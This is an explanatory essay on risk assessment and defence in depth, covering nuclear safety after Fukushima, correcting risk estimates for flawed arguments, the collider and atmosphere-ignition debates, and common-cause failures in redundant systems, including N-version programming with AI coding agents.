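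Someone must also decide what frequency is low enough. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed that nuclear power should never expose anyone to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and that designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, stress that Starr wanted engineers only to estimate the risk. He thought that in a democracy, others should decide how much risk to accept.

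### Structuralists and rationalists

As risk assessment improved, it showed that some existing precautions did little for safety. J. N. Sorensen and three colleagues described the resulting disagreement in a paper accompanying *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the head of the NRC.

People called structuralists repeatedly ask, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" They want a balance between preventing accidents and limiting the damage, regardless of the calculated risk. They think a plant should have a containment and an emergency plan even if its core seems almost certain never to melt, because the people who calculated that may have missed something.

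Rationalists first set a limit, such as one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. They then calculate whether the plant meets it and how uncertain that result is, and add layers of protection only to make up for the uncertainty. The committee acknowledged that a strict rationalist might find that a plant could meet its safety goals without a containment.

The committee leaned towards the rationalists because it had seen people use defence in depth to block sensible changes. It complained, for example, that vague appeals to the idea had delayed rules for digital control systems. But it also knew the calculations had gaps. Fire assessments at the time left out smoke damage, so the committee was willing to demand smoke barriers without a number to justify them.

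Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise in which regulators would require the main lines of defence for every plant and use calculations to settle the details wherever the calculations were good enough. They expected the rationalist approach to prevail eventually, as the calculations improved. They also conceded that neither side had a reliable way to tell how much protection is enough, so informed people have to discuss it and agree.

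The containment at Three Mile Island supports the structuralists, since it was built regardless of how likely anyone thought a meltdown was. The rationalists can point out that estimating the probabilities of sequences of failures had shown the importance of small leaks, which the traditional rules had missed. I doubt that either point is a reason to give up the other approach.

### Limits on precaution

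Regulators also have to decide when to stop adding precautions. In the United States, the backfit rule normally requires the NRC to show that a change to a plant that already has permission to operate would substantially increase safety, and that the increase justifies the cost. The NRC can skip the cost test if the plant needs the change to meet existing rules or to protect the public adequately.

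After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC used the second exception to make every plant prepare for a long loss of power and normal cooling after an extreme natural event. Plants bought portable pumps and generators, which are useful whatever the cause of the outage. NRC staff also recommended that some reactors have filters to trap radioactive material when operators release pressure from the containment. Their calculation alone didn't justify the cost, but they argued for the filters partly on grounds of defence in depth. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents and asked for more study of the filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea. Sweden, France and Germany had fitted such filters decades earlier.

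British law puts more of the burden on the owner. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the court held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The rule now applies to workplaces generally, including nuclear plants. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives the example of an explosion that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 20 people and injure 340. Given how unlikely the explosion is, preventing it over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300. The owner might still have to spend up to about £93,000, ten times as much, before the cost counted as grossly disproportionate.

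Both tests depend on an estimate of the probability, and a factor of ten in favour of safety can't make up for an estimate that is a hundred times too low.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed its Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s to withstand a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. According to the IAEA's 2015 report, designers found no historical records of tsunamis at the site or of earthquakes just offshore, which supported the low figure. TEPCO had also dug away much of the cliff at the site. The American Nuclear Society says the company did this to make access from the port easier. The main buildings of the first four reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea.

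In 2002 TEPCO raised its tsunami estimate to 5.7 metres, using a Japan Society of Civil Engineers method that assumed no tsunami would start in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima. That same year, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6%, or about 1 in 500 a year, for any particular stretch.

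*Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Omoto, 2016) reports that TEPCO's own 2006 study gave a much lower figure, about 1 in 100,000 a year for a wave of 10 metres. TEPCO describes the study as a trial of a method still in development, and the two figures aren't for exactly the same event. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that an earthquake of the kind the government body described would produce a wave reaching 15.7 metres at the plant.

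In July 2008 the engineers took the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. They thought a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to review the method first. He had some reason for doubt, since the government body had rated the reliability of its own forecast as low. But TEPCO took no temporary precautions during the review, and the regulator didn't demand any. In 2009 the company raised some pump motors to suit a new official estimate of 6.1 metres. It didn't tell the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011.

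Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. Japanese scientists hadn't considered one that large credible off Fukushima, although larger ones had struck Chile and Alaska in the 1960s. The shaking exceeded what the plant's designers had estimated for five of the six reactors, but they had left generous margins, and the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety equipment. The three reactors in operation shut down and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later a wave of roughly 15 metres flooded the generators, the electrical switchboards and most of the batteries.

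The flood defeated the first three levels of defence at once and most of the fourth. Without electricity, operators couldn't read important instruments. They brought in fire engines to pump water into the reactors, but the pressure inside was too high, and the valves that would have lowered it needed power. Three cores melted. At reactors 5 and 6, on slightly higher ground, one air-cooled generator survived and provided enough power to save both.

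The accident can't simply be blamed on the scientists who ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake, because TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake could produce a wave about as high as the one that struck. Flooding was also a known problem. In the 12 years before the accident, water had got into nuclear plants in France, India and Japan.

NAIIC, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, concluded that the Fukushima accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" (Banks, *The Fukushima accident*). It found that TEPCO's managers and the regulators had deliberately put off decisions (Common Dreams, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012). The commission described the relationship between them as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control (Nuclear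 Engineering International).

A weak safety culture is another common explanation. International House of Japan (2026) cites a US National Academies finding that it was an important contributing factor. That is probably right, but INSAG-4 had been available for 20 years, and a weak culture is much easier to diagnose after an accident than before one.

### Onagawa and Tokai Daini

Two other plants on the same coast survived. Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. When the company planned the plant in the late 1960s, the records suggested waves of only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president who remembered the region's old tsunamis, argued for much higher ground, and the company built at 14.8 metres. The earthquake lowered the site by about a metre, leaving it less than a metre above the wave. Some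 water still came in through an opening for a tide gauge and disabled part of one reactor's emergency equipment. All three reactors shut down safely, and several hundred local people took shelter at the plant.

The Tokai Daini nuclear plant is south of Fukushima, in Ibaraki Prefecture. In 2007 the prefecture published new tsunami estimates. In response, the Japan Atomic Power Company built a 6.1-metre wall around the plant's seawater pumps, outside an older 4.9-metre wall. In 2011 the plant lost outside power, and the tsunami reached about 5.4 metres. Workers hadn't finished sealing part of the new wall, so water got through and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. TEPCO had checked the same Ibaraki estimates against its own plants and found that they predicted no wave higher than it had already allowed for.

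The plants survived for different reasons. Tohoku Electric built well above the height its calculation required, while choosing higher ground was still easy. Japan Atomic Power acted on an official estimate within a few years, before anyone could be sure it was right. TEPCO also had a worrying estimate but waited for more certainty.

### Predicted and actual core melts

Rasmussen's team expected one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. By the mid-2020s the world's nuclear power plants had accumulated roughly that many. Five cores had melted or been destroyed in that time, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The observed rate is

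5 / 20,000 = 1 in 4,000 reactor-years,

which is five times the prediction.

Counting cores is a little unfair, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting accidents gives 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing three or more accidents by now. With only three events, the usual 95% range for the true rate is wide, from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, and it includes Rasmussen's estimate.

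The comparison has other weaknesses. Rasmussen studied two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design and no containment. The total also depends on what counts as a melt and which reactors are included. For example, some fuel melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, an experimental power reactor near Detroit. Engineers have improved plants after each accident, so the historical average may overstate the risk at today's reactors, though it may understate it at a few badly sited ones.

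For newer designs, the operating record is almost no help in checking estimates of accident risk. Westinghouse has estimated that its AP1000 reactor would suffer core damage about once in 2 million reactor-years. Even if the few AP1000s in operation ran perfectly for decades, engineers couldn't tell whether the true rate was once in 2 million reactor-years or once in 20,000.

The record gives some reason to suspect that official estimates have been too low, mainly because of what they left out. The IAEA found that Fukushima's risk assessments hadn't considered flooding inside the plant and had been optimistic about how well operators would cope. Leaving out flooding mattered far more than any error in the estimated failure rates of pumps.

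### The warnings that came to nothing

Any disaster can look foreseeable afterwards if people search the files for someone who predicted it. TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate is famous because a large tsunami did strike the plant. Engineers elsewhere may have warned about dozens of other dangers that never materialised, and no parliamentary commission has held hearings about those warnings. A company could not afford to spend tens of billions of yen on every such warning.

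By contrast, engineers decided long ago that the sudden bursting of a reactor vessel was too unlikely to need a separate defence, and so far no vessel at a commercial power plant has burst. Yet in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure.

The NRC has catalogued more than 800 possible safety problems since the 1970s and has dropped many of them as too unlikely or too minor to need new rules. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. This suggests that it is often reasonable to dismiss a danger after examining it properly, although a few thousand reactor-years is too little experience to test judgements about very rare accidents.

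It is fairer to judge TEPCO's managers on what they knew in 2008. Suppose the sea wall would have cost 50 billion yen and protected the plant for 30 years. The Japanese government estimates that the accident cost about 23 trillion yen. If the yearly chance of such an accident was 1 in 100,000, as TEPCO estimated, the wall would have prevented an average loss of about 7 billion yen, so it wasn't worth building. If the chance was 1 in 500, as the government body estimated, the wall would have prevented an average loss of about 1.4 trillion yen, or 28 times its cost. The wall would pay for itself if the yearly chance was above about 1 in 14,000. To reject it as too expensive, the managers needed to be confident that the government body's estimate was nearly 30 times too high.

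Even so, a four-year project that began in July 2008 would have finished more than a year too late. Only something quicker could have helped, such as watertight doors, or spare batteries and a generator on higher ground. These would also have cost far less than a wall and been useful in other kinds of flood.

Japanese judges have disagreed about how much the managers should have foreseen. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence. It thought that shutting the plant down was the only sure way to have avoided the accident, and that the 2002 forecast wasn't reliable enough to oblige them to do so. In 2022 another Tokyo court ruled for shareholders and ordered former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but a higher court overturned that decision in 2025.

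## How far can a judgement of implausibility be trusted?

TEPCO's study put the chance of a 10-metre wave at Fukushima at about 1 in 100,000 a year. At that probability, a sea wall wasn't worth building. But the managers also had to allow for the chance that the study was wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula for doing so.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

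A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the actual probability of an event, one has to add the chance that it happens because the argument is flawed:

P(event) = P(event | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(event | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in 1,000 of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks a catastrophe unlikely, again one in 1,000. Then

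P(event) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000.

The risk is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

TEPCO's managers could have done the same calculation. If they had given their own study a 90% chance of being right and the government body's figure of 1 in 500 a 10% chance, the combined risk would have been about 1 in 4,800 a year, well above the 1 in 14,000 at which the wall would have paid for itself. Rejecting the wall on cost would have been justified only if they were at least about 97% sure that their own study was right.

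A mistake could also mean the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by only a tiny amount, so allowing for mistakes raises it. For an ordinary risk of 10%, a small chance of a flaw makes hardly any difference.

The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. A mistake in the proof that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge fall down. Here is how the total changes when the report's figure stays at one in a billion:

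| Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

In the last row, doubt about the argument only doubles the risk. Anyone who uses the formula to warn of a danger therefore needs some reason to think that the danger would be real if the argument were flawed.

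Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

### How often do scientific arguments fail?

Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. Researchers who studied these retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a minimum, because a paper can be wrong without anyone retracting it. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

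None of these studies measured how often safety arguments fail, so one in 1,000 is a guess. Most of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which rarely change a conclusion, and people who calculate the chance of destroying a city presumably check their work more often than a busy nurse can. But a figure of one in a million would be hard to defend for a long argument about unfamiliar physics. Core melts in the nuclear industry have also been five times as frequent as predicted in 1975, which is no reason for greater confidence.

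A check that finds one kind of mistake in an argument can miss another. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Somebody repeating the calculation could have caught the mismatch.

The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. Repeating the calculation would not have revealed the mistake. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Lord Kelvin also left out something important when he calculated from the Earth's heat in the 19th century that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but he could not have included the heat from radioactivity because nobody had discovered it.

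A second argument for safety is most useful if it depends on different theory and data from the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If both rely on the same mistaken assumption, the second does not make the conclusion more reliable.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could set off nuclear reactions between nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the reactions released enough heat to keep themselves going, they might spread around the world. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* reprints an interview in which Hans Bethe, who was in the group, recalled that Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to report the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Oppenheimer would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory.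 Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague then made a fuller analysis, which Los Alamos issued in 1946 as report LA-602. They compared the energy burning nitrogen would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they didn't know a figure, they used a value that made the danger look worse. They concluded that the losses always exceeded the gains, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

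At the most dangerous temperature, the air's energy losses were only about 1.6 times its gains. That margin looks small compared with the Castle Bravo error, in which the yield was about two to four times the prediction. But the conclusion had other support, since no bomb then planned could heat enough air to such a temperature, and the main comparison left out another way for the air to lose energy.

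The report was also frank about its limits. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) notes that the report mentioned a "distant probability" of some more complicated kind of burning. The report called more research highly desirable because its argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. It did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent couldn't see how anybody had calculated it. He asked Bethe in 2000, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. If the figure had been right, the expected number of deaths from the test would have been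 about 7,000, given a world population of about 2.3 billion.

Bethe was so sure of the physics that he didn't think about the question when he watched the first test in July 1945. He said that Compton, who had never seen the calculations, kept worrying. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* calls the episode an admirable example of care in wartime, while Ord has criticised the physicists for going ahead when they might have made an error. The physicists deserve credit for investigating a strange idea instead of laughing at it. But secrecy limited how many outsiders could look for mistakes, and the public had no say in whether to take the risk.

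### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader of *Scientific American* wrote to ask whether it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but mentioned that the collider might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a kind of quark missing from ordinary atoms. In the worst case, a strangelet would keep absorbing the nuclei around it until it had converted the whole Earth. Wilczek thought this implausible too, but newspapers took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked him and three other physicists for a safety review.

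In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued that four unlikely conditions would all have to hold for strangelets to cause a disaster, among them that strangelets are negatively charged and that small ones last long enough to do damage. They relied mainly on theory but also appealed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Cosmic rays have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei there, mostly at lower energies than RHIC's, and the Moon has survived. The reviewers admitted that this evidence would not rule out a disaster if, for instance, only collisions between gold nuclei produced strangelets.

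A separate team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk over RHIC's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. The team concluded that the machine could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this was a mistake, because if the risk were at that limit, it would be 1 in 500 million a year, and running the collider for that long would probably destroy the Earth.

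Kent also multiplied the limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The CERN team's leader called the multiplication absurd. The Brookhaven reviewers at first said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed such reassurances after Kent complained. Kent stressed that these were upper limits, and that the true risk was zero if current theory was correct.

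The CERN team's argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than a limit of 1 in 50 million. On the other side, Jaffe and colleagues had already made the good point that the assumptions needed to invalidate the cosmic-ray evidence would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely to appear at RHIC.

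Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a subtler problem in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, five years after RHIC started running. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would see a long history of survival even if most planets were destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to correct for this, and concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a planet at most once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* then claimed that their correction contained a fundamental error.

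The arguments about black holes changed more than once. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers called a collider powerful enough to make one "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, other physicists calculated that if space has extra dimensions, CERN's planned Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might make one every second. CERN's 2003 review said that any such black holes would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. Nobody had observed this evaporation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped persuade physicists that Hawking was right, wrote with a colleague that the question was still open. He later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

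*The Black Hole Case* describes this as a series of retreats, in which physicists dropped one supposedly certain argument and were just as certain of the next. That is a fair criticism of their tone, but the case for safety also got stronger. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times. They saw a gap in this evidence, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the planet, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay.

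They filled the gap with several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Tiny black holes should decay immediately. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and it has shown no visible harm in billions of years. If they were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have stopped them. Any that could consume the Earth quickly would have consumed those stars too, yet astronomers can see old stars of this kind.

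Ord and colleagues praised this way of arguing but didn't think it settled the matter. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they said nobody had shown this. Most physicists would probably reply that the risk was far below 0.15%, since an error in the reasoning about black holes has no effect on whether the collider produces them. They may well be right, but they would be relying on judgement rather than calculation.

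Some physicists claimed much lower probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano of CERN spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Such a figure can describe what a theory implies, but not how sure a person should be. Even if the chance of a flaw in the reasoning is only one in a billion, and the risk given a flaw is also one in a billion, together they contribute a risk of 10^-18, which is far higher than 10^-40.

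The LHC has run for years without causing a catastrophe, but that would have been almost certain even if the risk had been one in a million, so it doesn't settle who was right. Physicists have at least begun to assess such risks earlier, before a collider is built. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful.

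### What a precaution is worth

An estimate of the risk, corrected for possible mistakes, can be compared with the price of a precaution. The precaution is worth taking when

probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost + expected harm from the precaution.

Suppose the failure in the earlier example would cause a loss of $10 billion, and a precaution would remove 90% of the risk. The precaution is worth $9 at the report's figure of one in a billion, and about $9,000 at the corrected figure of one in a million. So doubt about the argument justifies spending $5,000 on the precaution, if it does little harm of its own. Spending $1 million would be justified only if the probability were above 1 in 9,000.

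It may make more sense for the company to pay for a review of the argument first, and to buy the expensive precaution only if the review finds a serious flaw. Suppose an independent reviewer would notice half of all serious flaws, which gives her a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding one here. If she does, the estimated risk rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, and the $1 million precaution would prevent an average loss of $9 million. A 1 in 2,000 chance of that $8 million net gain makes the review worth up to $4,000.

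Economists have also studied how much to spend when a company can buy more or less protection. The best-known result is by Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, from 2002. They start with the expected loss from a security breach if the company spends nothing extra, which is the probability of a breach (v) multiplied by the loss (L). The company should keep spending until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad classes of formulas linking spending to risk, the best amount (z*) never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss:

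z* ≤ vL / e, where e ≈ 2.718.

For example, a company might expect to lose $400,000 from breaches. Spending $100,000 on security would halve that to $200,000, and spending $200,000 would cut it to a third of the original, about $133,000. The second $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by only about $67,000 more, so the company should spend only the first $100,000, which is 25% of the original expected loss.

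The 37% limit depends on returns that diminish in roughly this way. The model also assumes that perfect security is impossible, as Gordon and Loeb's university explains (University of Maryland, 2024). According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians have extended the result to many other formulas, but other researchers have found cases where it fails. For example, it would fail if a single $90,000 repair entirely removed an expected loss of $100,000, because the company should buy the repair even though it costs 90% of the expected loss.

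The limit is also no more reliable than the estimate of v, and the basic model leaves out losses to others, such as TJX's customers and their banks.

### Pascal's mugging

The decision rule can give absurd results if people can imagine any loss they like. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill 10^30 people. You think there is one chance in 10^20 that he is telling the truth. Multiplying the two gives 10 billion expected deaths, so under the rule you should hand over the wallet. If you thought his story even less likely, he could threaten more people. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it sensible to believe in God.

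Critics of far-fetched precautions object that if any safety argument might be flawed, and the loss might be the whole world, it seems that nobody should do anything. Ord and colleagues consider the example of dropping a pencil. No one can prove that this won't destroy the world, but no one knows of a way that it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reasoning is sensible for pencils, but it is less clear that the possibilities cancel exactly, and with a large enough imagined loss the smallest difference would decide the matter.

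Another reply is that a bigger threat deserves more disbelief. Anyone can add zeros to a number, so the size of the stranger's claim, that 10^30 lives depend on him, is a reason to doubt it. It also helps to count only losses that somebody can defend. A 10^-40 chance of killing everyone alive is far too small to matter. Counting future lives would not change that, even at Kent's rough figure of 10^17, which assumes that humanity lasts another billion years.

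Many warnings that people dismiss as Pascal's mugging don't involve tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about AI, describing the claimed probabilities of disaster as "very far from tiny". Those probabilities may be wrong, but showing that takes evidence about AI, and the size of the possible loss is no reason to dismiss them.

### Ignoring risks below a threshold

A simple way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to ignore any risk below some threshold. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a middle-aged man's chance of dying on a given day and men of that age didn't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Compton, if Buck reported him correctly, set a threshold of three in a million for the end of the world.

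Kent objected to setting an acceptable level of risk without considering how many people would die. Under British guidance on radioactive waste, the risk to the few people most exposed should be below about one in a million a year. Since such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people, Kent reasoned that the limit for a catastrophe killing six billion should be about a billion times stricter, or 10^-15 a year. Counting future generations would lower it to 10^-22 a year.

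People told Kent that such limits would bring science to a halt. He thought it was too early to say, since nobody had tried to meet them. Further research before RHIC started, he thought, could have lowered the calculated bounds on the risk a good deal. But he conceded that new knowledge might save many lives, and that the chance of this could easily be greater than 10^-15. Others argued that a new risk is acceptable if it is small compared with natural ones, such as the roughly 1 in 100 million chance each year that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth.

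Another weakness of thresholds is that the answer depends on how people divide up the risks. Suppose an engineer ignores every failure with a probability below one in a million, and a machine has 100,000 separate ways to fail, each just under the threshold. The chance that at least one of them happens is nearly 10%. A threshold is safer if she applies it to the machine's total probability of failure, and only after adding the chance that her estimates are wrong.

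## How much safety does another layer add?

Suppose a system has ten layers of protection, each of which fails one time in ten, and disaster occurs only if all ten fail. If the layers fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of disaster is one in 10 billion. If the layers always fail together, the chance is one in ten, and the other nine layers add no safety. Dung and Mai (2025) use these figures in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to argue that AI developers who rely on defence in depth need to know which of their protections fail under the same conditions.

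### The beta-factor model

Real layers usually fall between the two extremes. In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw disables several layers at once, as the flood did at Fukushima. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, contamination and bad maintenance among the typical causes.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for them. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from causes that disable every layer, while the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability p, the chance that all n layers fail is approximately

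P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

If each layer fails one time in 100, and a tenth of those failures have causes shared by all the layers (β = 0.1), shared causes contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the probability that every layer fails. With two layers, independent failures add 0.009 × 0.009, for a total of about 0.00108, compared with 0.0001 if all failures were independent. A third layer lowers the total only to about 0.00100.

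| Layers | All failures independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The third layer may still be worth buying. If the failure of all the layers would cost $10 billion, adding the third prevents an average loss of about $800,000, not much less than the $990,000 it would prevent if the layers were independent. Assuming independence causes a larger error in the estimate of the remaining risk. With three layers, the average loss would appear to be $10,000, when it is actually about $10 million. With two layers in place, halving β would prevent about six times as much loss as adding a third.

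The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, whereas a real flood might reach two pumps out of three. More detailed models allow for partial failures but need more data, and even β is hard to estimate for equipment without a long history. Nuclear engineers have worked on the problem since Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* calls the first guideline on modelling such failures. They can draw on decades of records of pumps and generators that failed together, but AI developers have no comparable records for their safeguards.

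### Twenty-seven programs for one job

A spare pump protects well against wear because two pumps seldom wear out at the same moment, but a spare copy of a program doesn't protect against a bug because it has the same bug. Computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its flaps, and Swedish railways used pairs for signals.

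In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

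Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. The program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Students at different universities made the same errors, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group.

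The experiment used short programs, none much over 1,000 lines, all written for one problem. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works.

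That calculation is hard to justify by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, testers would have to run it for about 114,000 years to expect a single failure.

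Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

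Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three voting by majority. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. But at least one group in 20 failed 419 tests, because two of its members failed the same ones.

### Why people who never met make the same mistakes

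Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a model of this from the 1980s to a builder who makes mistakes and a checker who misses some of them:

P(mistake gets through) = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance.

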